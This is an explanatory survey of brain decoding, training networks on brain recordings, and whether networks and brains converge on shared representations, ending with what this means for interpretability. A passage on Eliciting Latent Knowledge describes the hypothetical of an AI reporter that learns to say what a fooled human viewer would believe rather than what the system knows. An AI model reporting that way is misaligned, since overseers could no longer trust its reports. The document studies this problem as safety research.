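MindEye2 (2024) trains on brain scans from several people and then adapts to a new person. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) reports that MindEye2 scored 93.5% with 40 hours of scans from the new person and 80.7% with one hour, on a pairwise test where guessing would score 50%. The test counts a reconstructed image as correct if its CLIP features are closer to those of the photograph the person saw than to those of another photograph. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026), one hour of data from a new person was enough to reconstruct images within seconds of the person seeing them. *A Cognitive Process-Inspired Architecture for Subject-Agnostic Brain Visual Decoding* (2025) decodes videos for people who contributed no training data, and its scores were on average 7% lower than those of a decoder trained on the same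 person.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Shirakawa and colleagues tested how much of the result came from the brain. They applied Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder and a similar one, Brain-Diffuser, to a second dataset whose test images did not overlap with its training images. The pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate, and the decoders turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic images. An older method without text features, iCNN, worked on both datasets. The laboratory that developed iCNN also collected the second dataset for it, so the comparison may favor iCNN somewhat.

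Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each photograph and presented the one most similar to the original. To test this procedure, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's responses among the test photographs, which destroyed the information about what the person had seen. They still got convincing pictures when they chose the best of five.

The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fall into only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and most test photographs closely resemble some of the training photographs. Suppose a decoder always identifies the right cluster but recovers nothing else about the photograph. If the clusters are equally common, the other photograph in a pairwise test comes from a different cluster 39 times in 40, and the decoder chooses correctly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time, so its score is 39/40 + 1/80, or 98.75%,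 which is higher than MindEye2's. A high pairwise score on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a decoder recovers anything beyond the kind of scene.

Shirakawa and colleagues also removed one cluster at a time from the training data. The decoder then often failed to place any of that cluster's test photographs correctly, although its pairwise scores often stayed above chance. A control decoder trained on the same number of photographs, including some from the cluster, did much better, so the smaller training set did not cause the failures.

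The regression itself explains part of this failure. For a new scan, ridge regression estimates the features as a weighted sum of the features of the training photographs:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_i m_i\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ lists the features of training photograph $i$, and $m_i$ is a weight that depends on the new scan and the training scans. Suppose the features have three axes, for animals, aircraft and snow. If the training photographs show only giraffes, at (1, 0, 0), and airplanes, at (0, 1, 0), every weighted sum is zero on the snow axis. The decoder therefore cannot produce a ski slope, however clearly the person's brain activity represents one. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

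More varied training images reduce the problem. In 2008, a decoder trained on 400 random 10-by-10 grids of light and dark squares could reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in its training set. It estimated the contrast at each location separately and then combined the estimates, so it could in principle produce any of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns.

Better brain data alone would not make the reconstructions accurate. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators a photograph's true features instead of features decoded from brain recordings, the pictures had the right subject but did not look like the original.

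### From a recording to text

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues decoded continuous language from fMRI after recording three people while they listened to 16 hours of stories. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) describes their decoder as an encoding model run in reverse. A language model proposes likely next words. For each candidate text, the encoding model uses GPT-1's activations to predict the brain response, and the decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted responses best match the scan.

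The output usually captures the gist rather than the exact words. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) gives an example in which a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the original. This output has six substitutions and three extra words against a seven-word original, so its error rate is 9/7, or 129%, although the meaning is close.

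The decoder could also identify which of five short stories a person was imagining, and it gave rough descriptions of silent films. According to NIH, it worked only on the person it was trained on, and participants could stop it from working by concentrating on something else.

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences from MEG recordings of people typing. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the data. For the best participant, half of the decoded sentences had at most one wrong word. EEG is much less suitable. The first version of the system got an average of 65% of characters wrong with EEG and 29% with MEG, according to InfoQ (2026).

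Typing also produces brain signals for finger movements, so decoding it successfully is weaker evidence about how the brain represents language. Training the system on typing also limits its practical use, because the people it is meant to help cannot type, as The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out.

### A decoder that read the clock

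*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on EEG and MEG from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. The network receives three seconds of recording from the start of each word. It decodes all the words of a sentence together, which improved accuracy by about half.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found that most of this gain does not depend on brain activity. If one word starts 0.2 seconds after another, their recordings share 2.8 seconds of signal, shifted by 0.2 seconds. A network can detect the shift and predict that the first word was short, perhaps "the". To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG with an artificial signal unrelated to the speech. The table gives the accuracy for the 50 most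 frequent words, where chance is 2%.

| Signal | Overlap available to the network | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| MEG from a listener | 22.3% | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal | 22.0% | 5.8% |

A network that received only the intervals between words reached 22.9%. Decoding each word separately from MEG gave 9.5%, so the brain recordings did contain some information about the words, but the usual procedure obscured how little. Jayalath and Parker Jones found the same timing effect in recordings from another 32 people and in other datasets.

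They then built a decoder that handles each word separately, averages its estimates over several times the person heard the word, and uses a language model to choose a plausible sentence. This worked much better than averaging the estimates of the old network, which had relied partly on timing. The next table compares its word error rates with those of the other text decoders. The figure for Tang and colleagues is from the study's preprint, as reported in Andy Matuschak's reading notes. Matuschak considers the figure misleading because their decoder was designed to recover the gist.

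| Decoder | Task and recording | Hours per person | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2023 | Hearing stories, fMRI | 16 | 92–94% |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, 2026 | Typing sentences, MEG | 10 | 39% |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones, one response per word | Hearing speech, MEG | about 80 | 65.6% |
| The same, five responses per word | Hearing speech, MEG | about 80 | 36.6% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. Jayalath and Parker Jones tested one listener on 100 short sentences with a vocabulary of 92 words, and they gave the decoder the number of words and the time each began. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gives 88% as the best earlier word error rate for decoding full sentences without surgery. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue against pooling such scores because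 picking a sentence from a list, transcribing it exactly and recovering its meaning are different tasks.

### When the language model does the work

Text decoders also need a control that removes the brain data. Suvakovic and colleagues built a decoder that feeds fMRI data directly into Llama, a language model from Meta. It picked the correct next word from 100 candidates 42.86% of the time, compared with the 1% expected by chance. When they replaced the entire scan with zeros, it was still right about 43% of the time, because Llama was predicting the next word from the preceding words.

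*Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) uses two finer controls. In one, GPT-2 writes the text without the MEG recording. In the other, it chooses from random words instead of a shortlist based on the recording. A decoder has to beat both before researchers can attribute its result to the recording.

A single decoded sentence can show the language model's contribution. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which introduced the first Brain2Qwerty, a participant typed "el bemeficio supera los riesfos", a misspelling of the Spanish for "the benefit outweighs the risks". The decoder returned the sentence with both typing errors corrected. The decoder may have picked up what the participant intended to type, but a language model would make the same corrections without access to that intention.

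### What a decoder reveals about shared representation

If a regression can recover a network's features from a scan, the brain activity contains information about some of what those features distinguish. Reverse predictivity also runs in this direction, measuring how well neurons predict a network's units, but decoding is much easier because it requires only the features that matter for the output, and the generator supplies the rest. Identifying one of 40 equally common clusters takes $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3 bits.

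Shirakawa and colleagues used a stricter test to compare networks. They checked whether the features decoded from a scan were closer to those of the correct photograph than to those of any of 8,859 training photographs. CLIP's features almost never passed, while features from the middle layers of VGG19, an ordinary image classifier, passed moderately often. Brain activity therefore contains details that a CLIP-based decoder misses, even though CLIP produces more realistic pictures.

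Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded a language model's features from fMRI recordings of people watching videos, then changed the words of a candidate description until its features matched the decoded ones. The descriptions were accurate even without data from the brain's language network, and the method also worked when people recalled a video. This extends the finding that language-model features of captions predict activity in visual cortex. Some of a scene's content is arranged similarly in a language model and in brain areas that do not process language, as expected under the universal-convergence view. But the regression used for decoding was fitted to captions of the videos, so it could recover only what captions describe.

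### Adding brain recordings to the training objective

Decoding leaves the network as it is. In neural fine-tuning, researchers change the network's weights to reduce a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{task}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{neural}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neural}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures the network's errors on its original task, such as labeling photographs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neural}}$ measures how far the network's predictions of brain responses are from the recorded ones. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. Without the first term, the network could lose its ability to do the original task.

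In 2023 Joel Dapello and colleagues fine-tuned networks to make a late layer more like macaque IT while still training them on object labels. The more IT-like networks made errors more like people's and were harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. Both improvements carried over to images in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the training set. The image decoders similarly failed on clusters left out of their training data.

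Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned networks on six datasets of fMRI, EEG, MEG and electrode recordings. They first fitted a regression that predicts the brain recordings from the network's activity, then froze it so that only changes in the network could reduce the neural loss. The table gives the average change in alignment for a small vision transformer under two training schedules, a gentle one and one with more and larger steps.

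| Where they tested the network | Gentle schedule | Aggressive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset used for fine-tuning | +0.011 | −0.162 |
| Another dataset with the same type of recording | +0.006 | −0.051 |
| A dataset with a different type of recording | +0.005 | −0.040 |

The gains were small. The gentle schedule raised average alignment across all the datasets from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at labeling photographs fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. However, alignment kept rising with the number of brain recordings, whereas it levels off with additional ordinary training. Fine-tuning on later visual areas helped more than fine-tuning on early ones, and convolutional networks gained little or nothing.

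The networks probably didn't learn only the quirks of one scanner, because the improvements transferred between datasets. The images may explain some of this transfer, since five of the eight test datasets use pictures from the same collection, THINGS. But fine-tuning on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which uses other photographs, improved predictions for one of the THINGS datasets recorded with EEG.

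### Brain content or regularization

Regularization is anything in training that constrains a network, such as a penalty on large weights. It can improve a network without giving it new information. Training on brain recordings could help in the same way, for instance by discouraging features that depend on tiny details of an image.

Some changes to training raise a network's brain score without training it on brain recordings. Gokce and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes to its input designed to fool it, improved a convolutional network's alignment with the brain. Qian and colleagues found no improvement using a different measure, so the effect depends on how researchers compare networks with brains.

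In an August 2026 experiment, Kostousov and colleagues more than doubled reverse predictivity by adding a penalty on how a layer spread its activity over dimensions. They used neural data only for testing. Earlier research had found that the variance in visual cortex falls off across dimensions with an exponent of about 1. The networks with the best reverse predictivity had exponents of 1.2 to 1.6, so they scored higher as they moved past the brain's value. This supports the suspicion that simpler activity raised the score, rather than greater similarity to the brain.

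One control shuffles the brain responses so that they no longer match the images. When Gokce and colleagues did this, alignment fell substantially, both on the dataset used for fine-tuning and on others. Fine-tuning therefore needs the correct responses, not just a second loss. But shuffled responses are a poor comparison for a useful regularizer, because training a network on targets it cannot predict may damage it. A stronger control replaces the brain responses with another informative target.

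Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva included both kinds of control in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They trained wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's audio encoder to predict fMRI from people who had each heard 6.4 hours of stories, using a separate copy of each model for each person and no task loss. The trained models predicted new recordings from language regions better and relied less on simple sound features to do so. They also improved on several language tasks.

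These models did better than versions trained on fMRI recordings shuffled in blocks and versions trained to imitate a speech model almost nine times as large. Further training on the stories' audio alone gave little or no improvement on the language tasks. The gains thus depended on the content of the fMRI recordings.

Training on the activations of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, helped on the same two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. The researchers take this as a sign that brain-tuning adds information about meaning. But one of the two tasks was identifying speech sounds, which is an odd test of meaning. The result also suggests that some of what the speech models gained from brain recordings could be obtained from text instead.

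## Whether capable networks and brains converge on one representation

According to the universal-convergence view, text models and brains represent the world in much the same way, so text models can partly replace brain recordings in training. The best-known version of this view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Most of the evidence for it comes from comparing artificial networks with one another.

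### Evidence from images and captions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity between two networks by comparing nearest neighbors. For each item in a test set, they listed the items that produce the most similar activity in one network, did the same for the second network, and calculated the share of neighbors on both lists. If each network has ten neighbors for a photograph of a beach and three are on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. The score is the average overlap across all items.

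Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did. The researchers also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

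They proposed three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, as the contravariance principle also holds.
- **More capacity.** If a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to reach it, while small ones may settle on different approximations.
- **A bias toward simple solutions.** A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favors simple fits, and more strongly in larger networks.

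The third cause is needed to support the second, because extra capacity alone could make networks less alike, as Cao and Yamins expected.

Huh and colleagues also showed mathematically how images and text could lead to the same representation. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur together from observations paired at random. Under certain conditions, the similarity such a network $f$ assigns to two observations $a$ and $b$ is

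$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. If beaches and boats each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5. If every event had exactly one image and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pixels and words, so both networks would learn the same similarities.

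Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues themselves give. When they used more detailed captions, the language models' representations were more similar to those of the vision models.

### How width and depth raise the score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more alike by chance. One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. In a finite test set, even unrelated units covary slightly by chance. CKA squares these covariances, so positive and negative ones don't cancel out, and wider layers have more of them. For two layers of $d$ units filled with unrelated random numbers, CKA on $n$ items is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000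 units.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of ten layers have 100 pairs, while networks of 25 and 40 layers have 1,000. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 would average 3.2. Neighboring layers are alike, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the scores of deeper networks.

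To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network so that images no longer matched their captions. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times. The threshold $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed, and the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

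A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

Neighbor overlap has a much lower chance level, which doesn't depend on width. With $n$ items, each item has $n-1$ possible neighbors, so two unrelated lists of $k$ neighbors have an expected overlap of

$$\frac{k}{n-1}=\frac{10}{999}\approx 0.01$$

for $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000$. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported, on a test set of about this size, is therefore about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers. It means that the two networks share 1.6 of ten neighbors on average, compared with 0.1 by chance.

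Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Convergence on overall geometry thus largely disappeared, while convergence on nearest neighbors remained. Gröger and colleagues also found that distances between neighbors differed across models. They proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near one another. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, since networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbors, but the reverse need not hold.

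### Which items are related, and how closely

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixes two differences, because neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances, using each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 images the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share that two networks' trees have in common. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and more capable models still tended to agree more.

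They then put both networks' distances on a common scale and gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. A link with lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$ counted as $\exp(-|\log D_X-\log D_Y|/t)$, where a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original score remained.

| Strictness | Credit for a 10% difference in length | Neighbor overlap | Tree overlap |
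|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $t=0.1$ | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $t=0.01$ | almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores necessarily fall as the test gets stricter, so the more informative result is that the advantage of more capable models also shrank. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

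The global part of this conclusion is doubtful. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the vision and language models, about 88% of the links the trees shared were nearest-neighbor links, so tree overlap also mostly measures local agreement.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend with capability weakens considerably when the test set grows from 1,024 pairs of images and captions to about a million. Two networks can agree on neighbors among a thousand varied images just by recognizing the same kinds of scene, but a million images include many of each kind, so the networks also have to agree on finer distinctions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are informative enough, but vision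 and language models still agree far less than two models of the same kind.

### Whether scale alone is enough

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist however large the networks become.

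A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another. LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved that JEPAs trained separately on images and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. Language models instead learn from parts of a single document. The choice of training pairs can matter much more than model size, since the representations of a text JEPA with 109 million weights matched those of two vision models better than any tested language model's did, including models with up to 72 billion weights.

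Agreement between language models is easier to explain because they learn from similar text. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which a rotation and a change of scale translate one language model's activity into another's. This is strong evidence of convergence within text, but it doesn't test the claim about images, sounds or brains.

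### Do more capable models become more like brains?

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains by treating brain activity as another view of the same world. On this view, whatever makes capable networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used CKA to compare 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI from people viewing photographs. Better-performing models tended to align more closely with the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for the language models, which received captions, and 0.53 for the vision models. Shen and colleagues call this convergent evolution, like the separate evolution of similar eyes in vertebrates and octopuses.

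Larger language models usually perform better and have wider layers, so chance similarity could explain part of the 0.89. The pattern of alignment was nearly identical from person to person, with correlations of at least 0.997 for language models. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of universal principles, but an effect of width would also be the same for everyone. They also found that brain alignment rose before task performance during training. Width can't explain this because it stays fixed, but general features that any network learns early could.

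### Dimensions that many networks share

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked for the part of a network's activity that resembles the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, they split each layer's activity into uncorrelated dimensions. They measured how well other networks could predict each dimension, which they call its universality, and how well fMRI from each of eight people could predict it. The people and the networks received the same 872 photographs.

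Chen and Bonner did this for 20 copies of one network with different random starting weights, 19 networks with different architectures, and nine trained on different tasks. Most dimensions were specific to one network, and the brain data could not predict them. The brain data best predicted the few dimensions that nearly all the networks shared. Hardly any dimensions were shared with the brain but specific to one architecture or task. Reducing each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions left its RSA score with visual cortex about the same or slightly higher.

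Networks with random weights also share some dimensions, because the same photographs pass through similar filters. But these dimensions were much less like the brain's, so the match with the brain depends on learning. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as people, animals, food and sports, while the least universal ones did not.

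These results are good evidence that a network's architecture and task have little effect on which of its dimensions resemble the brain. They are weaker evidence about the role of the training images, because the networks in each group were trained on the same image collection. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner also found shared dimensions in four networks trained on different kinds of images, including one trained on faces.

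In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Eghbal Hosseini, Ev Fedorenko and colleagues selected some sentences and images that different models represented similarly and others that they represented differently. The models matched the brain better on the stimuli they represented similarly. A common core shared by models and brains would explain this result, but those stimuli might also have simpler or clearer content that any system would represent in much the same way.

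Hebart found that the dimensions shared by many vision models also predict people's judgments of how similar objects are. The match may also depend on a small part of the network in models that combine video, sound and text. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a small subset of features whose removal worsened predictions of brain activity in all three models they tested.

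### How a small shared core can hide large differences

In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault treats convergence as the default and lists ways in which networks and brains still differ. One is that networks explain only about half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, as they did ten years ago. Larger training sets don't seem to help, although more brain recordings might close part of the gap. Another is that brain responses predict network units poorly (low "reverse predictivity"), which suggests that the networks have many dimensions the brain lacks.

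This seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's finding that a few dimensions are enough for a good RSA score. Mineault's explanation is that RSA mainly reflects high-variance dimensions, and most of a network's dimensions each have little variance.

Suppose that a network and a brain area each have 1,000 dimensions, and the variance along the $i$-th largest is proportional to $1/i$. They share the ten largest dimensions exactly, and the other 990 are unrelated. The shared dimensions contain 39% of the variance in each system. CKA weights each dimension by its squared variance, so with enough images to make chance similarity negligible, the score is

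$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10}1/i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000}1/i^2}=\frac{1.55}{1.64}\approx 0.94.$$

A researcher using centered kernel alignment (CKA) would conclude that the two systems are nearly identical, even though predicting one from the other would explain only 39% of the variance and show no match along 99% of the dimensions.

How quickly variance falls from the largest dimension to the smallest may also differ between networks and brains. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues found that variance in the $i$-th largest dimension of mouse V1 activity is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1. They argued that this value is a compromise, because tiny changes to an image could cause abrupt changes in the response if variance fell more slowly, and the neurons could represent fewer distinctions if it fell faster. Mineault argues that networks make this trade-off differently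 from brains.

However, there may be no single spectrum for networks to match. Estimates of $\alpha$ vary between brain experiments, and a network's spectrum depends on its architecture and training. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) found a power law in most areas of the human ventral stream but a different geometry in some higher-order visual areas.

Comparing people with one another gives a better idea of how much a network should share with a brain. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that variance in human visual cortex follows a power law over very many dimensions, and that people largely share these dimensions, including many with low variance. A network that shared only the ten dimensions with the most variance would therefore lack much of what two people have in common.

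## What convergence would mean for interpretability and shared concepts

Interpretability researchers study what a network's internal activity represents and how the network uses it. If networks and people divide the world into much the same categories, researchers should be able to find human concepts such as "animal" or "lie" inside a network, and much of what they learn about one network should hold for others. The small core of representations that networks and brains share makes this plausible for some concepts, but not for all the important ones.

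### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth stated a strong form of this hope in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction here is a short summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to things far away from it. Suppose a box contains many bouncing balls. Collisions soon scramble all information about where each ball started, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. A distant observer can use only those three numbers.

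Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts: most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. It concerns individual concepts, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns how whole sets of items relate to one another. If Wentworth's hypothesis is true, engineers could specify "tree" or "person" to an AI system without ambiguity. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique of this work, separates the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical description of abstractions, so the mathematics could fail without refuting the hypothesis.

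In the LessWrong discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objected that the concept "tree" may depend mostly on trees, while "justice" also depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history, which another kind of mind would not share. Another pointed out that even people, who have the same kind of brain, form different concepts. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands keep track of a third, sometimes imaginary, island, and Western anthropologists struggled to understand its purpose.

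Wentworth replied that minds do not all need to use the same abstractions. People who have never encountered snow, for example, will have no concept of it. But Wentworth expects the possible abstractions to be discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so that pointing roughly at a concept is enough to identify it.

### Locating human concepts in a model

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why this matters for safety. People mostly care about things they infer, such as whether someone else is happy, rather than the light reaching their eyes. An AI system that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds may learn only to keep atrocities out of the news. To do better, it needs something in its model of the world that corresponds to what people care about. Sometimes its model will contain no such thing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

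The Alignment Research Center likewise describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) calls the central part of this problem ontology identification. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera, and the system might know it. Researchers therefore train a "reporter" to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

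The goal is a reporter that translates what the system knows, but training could instead produce one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. If the people who label the training examples are never fooled, both reporters answer every example correctly. Their answers differ only when someone makes the video misleading, which is when the answer matters most.

Similarity to the brain would not solve this problem and could make it worse. When a person watching the video believes a diamond is there, their brain represents a diamond. Searching the network for the activity that best matches the viewer's brain could therefore produce the wrong reporter.

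ARC also considers how an AI's concepts might differ from ours. The AI might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict society from principles that don't involve individuals. ARC worries most about "messy" mismatches, in which people would not recognize the AI's concepts as abstractions. The evidence for convergence makes such a mismatch less likely for everyday objects, but it is much less informative about knowledge that people do not have. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since defined the problem formally, using diagrams of how variables and decisions influence one another.

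### What a similarity score leaves open

Two systems can match perfectly on every common measure and still divide the same information differently among their units. For example, one system could have a unit for whether something is an animal ($a$) and another for whether it is large ($s$), each with a value of 1 for yes and −1 for no. A second system could have units $u=a+s$ and $v=a-s$.

| | $a$ (animal) | $s$ (large) | $u$ | $v$ |
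|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mouse | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Truck | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Coin | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Both systems describe the same plane, with axes turned by 45 degrees. Since $a=(u+v)/2$ and $s=(u-v)/2$, a regression predicts each system perfectly from the other. Every distance in the second system is $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance in the first, so RSA and CKA also give perfect scores. But neither $u$ nor $v$ is a human concept. Setting $u$ to zero for the elephant to remove the information about its size would also remove the information that it is an animal.

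A high similarity score between two systems supports the hope that researchers who already have the concept "animal" and some labeled examples can use regression to find its direction in the second system. The score doesn't show which directions that system treats as separate, or whether it uses the direction they found.

In large language models, single units are rarely a good guide to concepts. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 0% and 35% of units respond to only one concept. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to find features that are rarely active, assuming that any one input involves few concepts. But sparse features don't necessarily match human concepts. In the table, $u$ and $v$ give the sparser description because only one of them is active for each item.

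Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activation space affects the model's behavior by changing the activation along that direction. Mineault and colleagues describe Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's language model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because its developers had amplified a feature for the bridge. This is evidence that the model uses the feature, and comparing the model with a brain could not have provided that evidence.

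### The concepts that people and networks use

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared individual concepts directly. They used 4.7 million judgments in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. For VGG-16, an image classifier, they found the two images in each set of three with the most similar activations in the layer before the output and counted the third as the network's choice. They then described each image by a short list of numbers that predicted these choices. They required the numbers to be non-negative and mostly near zero, which favors one set of axes over its rotations.

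The method produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged most of the human ones to be about meaning, such as whether something is food. More of VGG-16's dimensions were visual, such as roundness, or a mixture of the two. Four other networks, including CLIP, also leaned toward visual dimensions, though CLIP did so less. People and VGG-16 often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

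The best-matching pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but a close match could still mislead. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, yet it gave low values to some images of animals and high values to cages and mesh. The usual interpretability methods had not exposed such errors. Heatmaps of the important parts of an image and images generated to maximize a dimension both seemed to confirm the labels.

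These near misses count against Wentworth's claim that abstractions are discrete, since the network had something close to, but not the same as, "animal". Wentworth could answer that VGG-16, a 2014 design, had not yet learned the concept.

Models trained on language differ from people in the opposite direction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du, Fu and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5, using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using pictures. Both models, like people, had dimensions for animals, food and technology. They lacked the dimensions people had for white, red and tubular things, but had narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear. The models' dimensions matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies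 and places.

These results come from the models' answers, and a model's answers can be more human-like than its activations. Du and colleagues checked this in two open models using 48 objects. The table shows how well two measures of object similarity correlated with human judgments.

| Model | Similarity from the model's choices | Similarity from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
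| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Judging Qwen2-VL by its answers would overestimate how closely its activations follow human concepts. Part of the gap between answers and activations may come from the measure, which gives no extra weight to the directions that matter for the task. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, fitted a linear transformation of vision networks' activations to one set of human judgments, which substantially improved the match on two others. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A network's training data and objective affected the match, but its size and architecture had little effect. This doesn't fit the idea that scale alone leads capable networks to human concepts.

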